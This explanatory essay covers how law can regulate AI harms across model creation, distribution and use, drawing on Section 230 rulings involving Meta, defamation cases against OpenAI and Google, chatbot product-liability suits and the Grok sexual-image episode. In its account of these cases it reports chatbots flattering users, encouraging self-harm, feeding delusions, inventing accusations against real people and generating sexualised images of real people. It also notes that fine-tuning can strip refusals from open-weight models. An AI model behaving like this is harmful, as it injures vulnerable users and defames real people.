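# Controlling AI harms at creation, distribution or use

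## The stages of an AI system and the points where law can attach

A law against AI harms can bind the company that trains a model, the business that builds a product with it, the person who types a request, or the website that spreads the result. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. These bills have little in common, though the press calls them all "AI legislation". Colorado's AI Act deals with bias in automated decisions, while California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

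A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Generative models turn a prompt into text, images or code. An agent is a system that uses a model to take a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses someone else's model in a product or service is a deployer. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction between "providers" and "deployers".

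### From training data to an injured person

Suppose a health-advice company builds a chatbot on another firm's language model. The chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the user posts the advice on a social network, and a stranger follows it and falls ill.

The chip makers are furthest from the stranger. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. These firms strongly influence who can train a big model, but they cannot know that a given chip will be used to produce medical advice. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computing power, are somewhat closer. They already measure each customer's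 use to bill for it, and they can cut a customer off at once. Data suppliers provide scraped web pages and human labelling, so they influence what the model learns about medicines without knowing who will ask.

The developer has the most say over what the model can do. It picks the technical design, assembles the training data and trains the model, then usually fine-tunes it by training it further on narrower material. It also adds safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. After release, a host runs the model on servers. The host may be the developer or a cloud company, and there may be more firms in between. For example, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model, according to a dataset that Cen, Gailmard and colleagues built from public documents in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

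The deployer, here the health company, writes the chatbot's instructions, decides whether to show a warning, and knows that its customers will ask about doses. The user knows why they asked and chooses to post the answer. The social network probably cannot tell that a machine wrote the text, but it influences how many people see the post and can take it down.

The parties with the most power over the model know the least about the particular harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that when an AI system is built for one task, the developer and the deployer often work together and can foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model is far removed from the eventual injury. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes suppliers who keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and risks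 that arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's. A small deployer may also find a fault but have no access to the part that needs fixing, as Brown noted in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* therefore proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds a limit that seems right: owning the finished system does not by itself make a business responsible for layers it cannot control.

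The example simplifies by arranging the actors in a single line. Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in some 13,000 documents, and the links between these organisations form a network with loops. One company often has several roles. Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs a chatbot. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore recommend that lawmakers attach duties to roles rather than to particular companies.

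### Two pipelines

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides generative AI into eight stages for analysis under copyright law: human creative works, their conversion into data, the assembly of datasets, training, fine-tuning, deployment, generation of outputs, and alignment, in which developers rate outputs and adjust the system accordingly. Most of these stages are part of making a model, which happens once or a few times, while generation happens every time someone sends a prompt. Treating them as two pipelines is clearer, with one ending in a released model and the other running again for each output.

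"Creation" and "distribution" occur in both, and the words are ambiguous until one adds of what.

| | Of a model | Of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | A developer gathers data, trains the model and tests it | A user's prompt and a running model together produce a text, an image or a piece of code |
| Distribution | A developer or host publishes the weights, sells access or hosts copies | A user posts the result and a platform carries it |

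A ban on "distributing dangerous AI material" could require a website to take down a file of model weights, which would affect everything anyone might do with that copy of the model, or require a social network to take down one paragraph, which would affect only that paragraph. The usual terms for the stages avoid this confusion by separating model distribution from output distribution. The creation stage is everything done to make a model before its release, and model distribution is making it available to others. The use stage is running the model for a purpose, which produces outputs, and output distribution is hosting or spreading those outputs.

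The pipelines affect each other. Lee and colleagues call a model by itself an "inert artifact", since only experts with substantial computing power can use it until someone builds a service around it. Yet dataset curators' choices shape what users can later generate, and *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) notes that one actor's decisions can alter the copyright liability of another far away in the chain. With agents, the second pipeline can be very short. When the output is a command that runs on somebody's server, it can do damage without passing through any platform, so a law aimed at output distribution would not cover it.

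### Hosted models and open-weight models

How much a developer can do during the use stage depends on how it released the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this allows the developer to do: monitor usage, limit how many requests a customer makes, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. None of these controls works on a downloaded copy. Anyone who has downloaded the model can switch off any filter that sits outside it and fine-tune it to remove the refusals trained into it, and the developer may never find out.

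*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

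In practice, the contrast is a little less sharp. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though deletion doesn't affect copies already on other people's computers. Developers can also embed watermarks or fingerprints that help to trace a modified version back to its source, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says these are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor and refuse them, much as the developer of a hosted model can, but a refused customer can still download the weights.

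*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests options between fully open and fully closed release for the most capable models. Developers might release them in stages, let only verified researchers download the weights, or offer a closed environment for experiments. Biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank already vet researchers in this way.

Monitoring individual requests to control how AI is used affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run does, as Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*. This may be one reason the law has so far been slow to regulate use. Ansari surveyed rules in the EU, the US and the UK that apply above a threshold of computing power, and found that all of them measure the power used in training and none attaches a duty to individual uses.

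### Legal tools, before and after harm

A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority permits it, as US export controls on advanced chips do. A duty of care obliges a party to take reasonable precautions and makes it liable for harm caused by failing to do so. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to guard against discrimination. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software.

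An immunity protects a party from being sued. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, whether or not they remove it. US copyright law protects hosts more narrowly, and only if they remove infringing material after a proper notice. A criminal offence lets the state punish the wrongdoer directly. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent.

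Some of these tools, such as licences and compulsory safety tests, apply before any harm occurs, while others, such as duties to report incidents or remove content, apply afterwards. Liability applies after harm but can also help prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them, at least if it has the money to pay.

Curl and Rozenshtein think the choice between setting rules in advance and acting after a harm should often depend on the harm. Compensation does little for a person whom a wrong dose has permanently injured, and an attack on a power grid may be over before any court can act, so advance rules are worth more for such harms. But they require somebody to predict the harm, which is hard because AI has so many uses, and a rule based on a poor prediction burdens harmless conduct. Developers bear the cost of complying with advance rules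 and tend to pass it on to their customers. When the law applies only after the harm, the victim bears the loss first and then has to find a lawyer.

### Gatekeeper liability

Direct penalties work only on people whom the state can find and punish. It cannot reach a user who hides behind an anonymous account in another country, and in such cases the law has long turned to third parties. Kraakman (1986) set out a theory of this practice in *Gatekeepers*, defining gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. His examples included the lawyers and accountants of fraudulent companies. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a forged prescription is also a gatekeeper.

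*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeping. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Private incentives to stop it must be missing or inadequate. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

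For AI, the third condition is probably the hardest to meet. If a hosted model refuses to help with a cyberattack but a downloadable model of similar ability will help, the refusal prevents little. The fourth is also difficult, because the same request may come from a criminal or a security engineer.

Kraakman also distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper can do. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple check, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities is a bouncer. The developer of a hosted model could be a chaperone, because it sees the conversation as it happens. An open-weight developer can do none of these jobs for copies of its model once it has published the weights, because users no longer need its cooperation.

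Gatekeeping can hurt people who did nothing wrong, because a nervous gatekeeper turns away good customers with the bad. Kraakman counted this among its drawbacks. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Rory Van Loo warns that a badly designed gatekeeping scheme also gives the enforcing firm broad authority without accountability.

### Tractability and legitimacy

A control on AI can fail because it does not work, or because the state should not be imposing it in that form. The first question is whether the control is tractable, which means that it binds few enough actors for a regulator to supervise, their conduct is visible, they can prevent the harm, and there is little room for evasion. It also needs an agency with the staff and legal powers to enforce it. Deterrence research cited by Curl and Rozenshtein finds that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so making conduct visible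 may deter more violations than raising fines.

The second matter is legitimacy. A control is legitimate if it rests on clear legal authority, officials give reasons for their decisions, people can challenge those decisions, and it respects speech and burdens no more conduct than necessary. These requirements matter in practice. A 2023 executive order required US developers to report their largest training runs, but that duty ended when the next president revoked the order in January 2025. Federal courts have blocked laws on election deepfakes in Hawaii and California because their broad wording could chill parody and satire. Even if a power to cut companies off from cloud computing were lawful, officials could use it against firms the government dislikes.

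The two tests often conflict. Chip makers are few and their shipments are easy to count, but a limit on chips holds back medical research as much as weapons work. A rule against one harmful use leaves other uses alone, but the state then has to find offenders among a very large number of users.

Music file sharing shows the same difficulty without AI. In 1997 the US Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works even if they made no money from it. The legal authority was clear and each defendant had a right to a trial. But there were far too many offenders, and Zittrain observes that without more money for police and prosecutors the Act could not bring copying back to its earlier level. Napster, an early file-sharing service, was a much easier target because one company kept the central index of songs. In 2001 a court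 ordered it to stop the infringement, and the service then shut down. The company had been able to argue its case and appeal, but people who used the service for lawful files lost it too.

Newer programs had no central index. The Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, the maker of one such program, in 2005, but according to Zittrain the decision had no practical effect on the distribution and use of the software. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask for programs that the developers could recall or alter after a user had obtained them. That would be more workable, but it would give developers some control over every user's computer, including those of people who had copied nothing. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position, except that nobody yet has a reliable way to recall the weights. A law that relies on these developers therefore has to take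 effect before release.

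## Liability for what a chatbot or advertising tool writes

Napster lost under copyright law, which can make a company liable for what its users copy. American law gives companies far more protection when their users cause harm in other ways, such as by posting a libel or a fraudulent advertisement. Congress wrote that protection in the 1990s for services that carried other people's words. Courts now have to decide whether it also covers a company whose software writes the words.

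### How Section 230 works

Before the web, American defamation law distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper was liable for a libel in a reader's letter as if the paper had written it, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what a book contained. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York applied this distinction to an online service. CompuServe carried a daily gossip newsletter that another firm wrote and uploaded, and nobody at CompuServe read it first. The judge treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favour because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew of the statements they sued over.

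Prodigy, an online service, marketed itself to families. It filtered offensive words and appointed leaders for its message boards to enforce its guidelines. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York state court ruled in 1995 that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. A service that moderated its boards therefore faced more legal risk than one that ignored them. Congress reversed that result a year later with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

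The main clause of Section 230 blocks a claim if three conditions are met. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which includes practically any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of some information, for example by blaming it for failing to take a post down. And the information must come from "another information content provider". The main exceptions are federal criminal law and intellectual property, so Section 230 would not have protected Napster from copyright claims.

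For generative AI, the third element matters most. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A website and its user can therefore both be providers of the same text, and the website has no immunity for text it helped to create. But "development" is vague. Every website arranges and formats what its users post, so a broad reading would leave little of the immunity.

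The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed the meaning of "develop" in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), holding that a website develops content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com made its users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to match people with rooms. The compulsory questions met the court's test, because the alleged offence was discrimination in housing and the site had required people to supply the grounds for it. The site kept its immunity for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. Four years later it won the case, when the same court decided that the housing law did not apply to choosing a flatmate.

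EU law gives hosts weaker protection, which depends on what they know. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores material at a user's request is not liable for it while unaware that it is illegal, but must remove it promptly after finding out. The Act also forbids governments to make hosts monitor everything their users post. Suppose a user falsely accuses a shop of fraud and the shop complains. An American host can ignore the complaint and remain immune, although Congress has recently imposed a duty to remove intimate images. A European host risks liability if it ignores a well-founded complaint, so it has a reason to act on complaints, including some unfounded ones. Both the American and European protections apply only to material that somebody else supplied.

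### Two rulings on the same fraud

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on two lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over the same kind of fraud. Scammers bought advertisements in which reputable financiers seemed to offer investment advice. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where the scammers urged them to buy obscure Chinese shares. When the price had risen far enough, the scammers' partners sold their holdings. One of the companies, Pheton Holdings, lost roughly 90 per cent of its market value within minutes on 29 July 2025.

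The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who had lost money. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one of the advertisements, which appeared to show the television businessman Kevin O'Leary promoting a private group for stock tips. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into new text and images with generative AI. An advertiser who asked for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns would receive many versions, some with wording the advertiser had never typed. Judge Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired this wording but concluded that it was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*), and he refused Meta immunity. At this stage of a case a judge assumes that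 the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding about what the tool had written.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial advisers whose names and faces the scammers had used. They said in their complaint that the scammers had made and uploaded the advertisements, and they accused Meta of amplifying them by using machine learning to show them to the people most likely to respond. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Judge Seeborg compared the case with two earlier ones. A mother had sued a website whose features helped her son find a drug dealer, and a boy had sued the dating app Grindr for connecting him with men who assaulted him. Both lost because the features were "content neutral", meaning they worked the same way for lawful and unlawful messages.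 Seeborg thought Meta's targeting system was also content neutral and granted Meta immunity.

Seeborg also rejected the advisers' argument that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were. Under the Grindr decision, a service has no duty to warn users merely because third parties use it to commit crimes.

The two rulings fit the distinction between output creation and output distribution fairly well. In *Bouck* the investors sued Meta as the maker of an advertisement, while in *Suddeth* the advisers sued it as the carrier of one. As far as the court knew, though, the same tool could have produced both sets of advertisements. The cases differed in what the lawyers had alleged, and the advisers complained that the facts about Meta's role were in Meta's "exclusive possession". Section 230 is a defence that the company has to establish, so plaintiffs need only allege facts that put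 it in doubt. But a victim who cannot tell whether a person or a Meta tool wrote an advertisement may have trouble doing even that.

Although the investors got past Section 230, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act. This 1998 statute blocks most class actions under state law over false statements connected with trading in listed securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the lies, the investors were suing over Meta's own false statements about an investment, which made it a securities case, but that if the lies had not influenced them, their claims failed anyway. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. Goldman expects few plaintiffs to try again under federal securities law, which sets much stricter requirements for a complaint.

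The advisers in *Suddeth* amended their complaint and dropped the claims about the advertisements. They now concede that the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp chats, which Meta calls "fatal" to their case. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that Seeborg heard arguments in the case in early August.

### False accusations against real people

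In both Meta cases a criminal started the deception, but a chatbot can defame somebody even when its user means no harm. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and it produced a false account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon found that the account was wrong and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

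OpenAI did not rely on Section 230. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), the company argued that the journalist knew the statement was false and that its terms of use warned people about invented facts. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. The judge thought that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and what the journalist already knew. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was careless by industry standards, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. A plaintiff whose employer or bank had believed a similar answer would have a much better case.

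A court in Munich reached the opposite result a year later, on facts that were worse for Google. In January 2026, people who typed a German publishing house's name into Google could see a suggestion to add the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invented phone calls and frequent changes of name. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning did not mention the publisher, and none of the other linked pages connected the publisher with that business.

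The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google directed them to an online form, which they filled in. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a similar overview had appeared on 10 February.

German law makes a search engine liable for ordinary results only after somebody has alerted it to an obvious violation. The court, LG München I (2026), refused to extend this rule to Google's AI overview. The overview had its own structure, its own advice to readers and accusations that no linked page contained, so the court treated it as Google's own statement. A search engine cannot investigate every website it lists, but Google could have compared its summary with the linked pages. The court also rejected the argument that the internet would be unusable without AI summaries, since people can already navigate it using the links.

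Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview with a newspaper headline, for which the paper is liable even if the article inside corrects it. They also said the feature would be of little use if people had to check every answer. They held that Article 6 of the Digital Services Act did not apply, because Google did more than store other people's material.

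The judgment of 28 May 2026 forbids Google to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not award damages, and under German law an injunction of this kind requires no proof of fault. That explains part of the difference from the Georgia case, where Walters sought damages and had to show that OpenAI had been at least careless. Google has said it will appeal, Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

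German courts do not all agree. On 1 June a court in Berlin rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users see such a summary as a digest of other websites and that the search company only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this view, which is closer to the traditional treatment of intermediaries. The Berlin and Munich decisions may be easier to reconcile than they look, because whether a summary is Google's own advertising is a different question from who is liable for a false accusation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) counts decisions from Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm on Munich's side. The Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court, which may settle the question nationwide.

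### Chatbots as defective products

Defamation law covers false statements about people, so it doesn't help parents when a chatbot encourages their child to commit suicide. Several families in this position have instead brought product liability claims, arguing that the company designed a dangerous product or failed to warn people about it. This approach also helps them with Section 230, because a claim about design need not treat the company as the publisher of someone else's words.

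Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. The company relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) summarizes the ruling in its title but makes it sound less cautious than it was. Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it, and she declined to decide at that early stage whether the chatbot's output was protected speech.

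Conway also kept Google and the app's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, an organisation on the plaintiff's side, says Garcia adequately alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. Companies further up the supply chain can therefore face product liability if they knew enough. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so neither a jury nor an appeals court will test Conway's reasoning in that case.

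The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. It makes seven claims, beginning with strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn. Two negligence claims also cover design and warnings, in case the strict liability claims fail.

In its answer, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. A jury could believe both claims and still find that the chatbot's design made things worse. Because ChatGPT is a hosted model, there is a record of the conversations to use as evidence.

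The case is still pending. In February 2026 a California court grouped it with eleven others so that one judge can manage them all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

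Such plaintiffs still face the ordinary difficulties of a product liability case if they get past Section 230. A guide for AI companies on the legal website Mondaq cites a case in which a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims about a platform's design because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. Families of people who died can meet that requirement, but users who became deluded or dependent might not.

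State governments have also begun to sue, starting with Kentucky, which sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan mass shootings. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

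These suits rely heavily on consumer protection law, and especially on OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe. The advisers in *Suddeth* made a similar argument and lost, but there the danger came from other users of the platform. Here it comes from the company's own chatbot, so a court has much less reason to treat a claim about false assurances as a claim against a publisher. The states can also build on a recent success. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

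OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry, that no system can be perfect, and that it would rather work with states on rules for all AI companies. It has a point about the rules, because a settlement with eight attorneys general could determine how ChatGPT treats teenagers across the country without a vote by any legislature, and it would not bind OpenAI's competitors. But the states have to prove their allegations to a judge, and OpenAI can contest each one.

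The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who is hurt must show a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates under its control. If a deployer builds a defective model into its product, the victim can sue the model's developer as the maker of a component.

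The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation, so neither Walters nor the Munich publisher could have used it. It exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity, which may include some open-weight models.

The directive is less clear about harmful answers, because it says that information as such is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine will cite that decision.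 The patient can answer that the software's function is to produce advice, so consistently dangerous advice is a malfunction, just as consistently wrong readings would be in a glucose meter. The patient's argument seems stronger to me than the company's if tests show a recurring fault, but weaker if one odd conversation went wrong.

### Who supplied the words

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that Section 230 should cover generative tools because a tool's output depends on the user's request and, like a targeting system, it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. The argument is convincing for some outputs. If a scammer types in a false endorsement and asks for five versions of it, the lie is the scammer's, and the tool's better phrasing contributes little to what makes the advertisement unlawful. Under the *Roommates.com* test, a court could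 reasonably grant immunity.

This argument is much less convincing when the answer goes beyond the request. The journalist who asked about a gun-rights lawsuit supplied no accusation against Walters, and a person who asks whether a publisher runs scams has not said that it does. The people who wrote the web pages or the training data could be called the real authors when a summary accurately condenses one libellous page, but in the Munich case no linked page contained the central accusation. Section 230 requires the content to come from "another" provider, and a statement that the model invented has no other provider. Goldman reads *Bouck* in much this way, as protecting material that a model repeats but not new material.

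The Munich judges also reasoned that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google were immune as well, the victim of a false statement would have nobody to sue. When a user posts a libel on a platform, the victim can at least in principle sue that user.

The other argument for immunity is that liability would suppress useful answers. Grünecker warns of "overly restrictive content moderation", and the Munich case partly supports this worry. Google showed the court real customer reviews complaining of poor service and of paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court still prohibited the statements that the publisher withheld paid content and ignored written enquiries, because Google had to prove them and anonymous reviews were not proof. A cautious company might refuse to discuss complaints about any business, and shoppers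 would lose honest warnings along with false ones.

But a company that loses immunity can still win the lawsuit. OpenAI defeated Walters without Section 230, and Meta defeated the *Bouck* investors after losing immunity. Immunity mainly saves a company the cost of defending itself, which matters more to a small firm than to Meta. The danger of suppression depends more on what a plaintiff has to prove once immunity is gone. Baran and colleagues point out that a company that merely contributes to somebody else's fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under federal law without any intent. They think the *Bouck* court went further than necessary by calling Meta the creator.

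A requirement of fault would deal with most of this problem without giving companies immunity for statements that nobody else made. LG München I considered a version in which the duty to check an answer would begin only when somebody complains, and found that Google would have failed that test too. Such a duty is workable for a hosted service, because there are few providers and they can compare a disputed answer with its sources. But complying is harder than taking down a post, because a model writes a new answer each time and may repeat the accusation in other words, as Google's did eight days after the publisher's first letter.

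This liability also does little to stop determined criminals, who can write the advertisement with an open-weight model and upload it. Meta would then only be carrying the advertisement, and under *Suddeth* it would be immune.

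## Sexual images made with AI: rules for tool makers, users and platforms

A lawsuit does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual picture. The person who made it is often anonymous, and copies can spread long before a court hears the case. Britain, the EU and the United States have therefore passed rules specifically for this harm. Together, the rules cover almost every stage, from building the software to hosting the picture. Most took effect in 2026, after people had used a chatbot to make millions of these pictures.

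### Grok and X

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and runs it on X, the social network Musk also owns. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could ask Grok's account to put a woman in a photograph into a bikini or remove her clothes, and the account posted the result publicly.

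Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a higher estimate that includes images of men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, and sorted the sample with help from AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

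CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, but this number is less certain because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that CCDH did not assess whether the people in the pictures had consented. The total probably includes many pictures of adults in swimwear, which are lawful in many places, so it indicates the scale of the activity better than the number of crimes.

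X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. It also blocked such edits in countries where they are illegal and banned edits that put real people into revealing clothes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that, at first, Grok's separate app could still undress people after X restricted the feature.

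Governments had begun to act by then. Malaysia restricted access to Grok nationwide (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, 2026). On 12 January, Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duty to protect people from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). Three days later it welcomed X's changes but kept the investigation open. The next step would be a provisional decision, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Other regulators, including Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened their own investigations. X restricted the feature before any of these inquiries reached a decision. It could do so within days because Grok is a hosted model.

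Musk's companies trained Grok, ran it and published its pictures, so they could have stopped the pictures at any stage. Section 230 may not protect them from lawsuits, since their own software made the pictures. Usually different people train a model, run it and publish its pictures, and each law applies to only some of them.

| | A purpose-built app | A general model with weak safeguards | A private user | A copy on another site |
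|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on tools | Yes | Only if a reasonable person would think it is for this use | No | No |
| EU ban on AI systems | Yes | Yes, if such images are foreseeable and safeguards inadequate | No | No |
| British offences of creating and requesting | No | No | Yes, if the police find out | No, but sharing is a separate offence |
| US offence of publishing | No | No | Only a user who publishes the image | Yes, against the person who knowingly posts it |
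| US and British removal duties | Only for images on its own site | Only for images on its own site | No | Yes, after a new request |

### Bans on tools

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer a "generator of purported intimate images". Holder, a solicitor, explains that a purported intimate image appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not a genuine one. The offence covers programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and a director who agrees to the offence can also be imprisoned.

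A court must decide whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for this use. An app that advertises its ability to undress classmates clearly meets the test. A general image editor may not, even if some users undress people with it. If a company launched a feature like Grok's in Britain today, it would say that users were abusing an ordinary photo editor. A prosecutor might reply that the company had kept the feature running after everyone could see what it was for. The company would have a defence if it proved it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who had not consented.

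The offence covers British nationals and companies even when they act abroad. A foreign operator based overseas is much harder to prosecute, and the app's customer may be the only suspect British police can reach.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a stricter offence for tools made or adapted to produce child abuse images. Possessing such a tool is enough to commit the offence, the maximum sentence is five years, and having taken reasonable steps is not a defence. As of August 2026, the government had not brought the offence into force.

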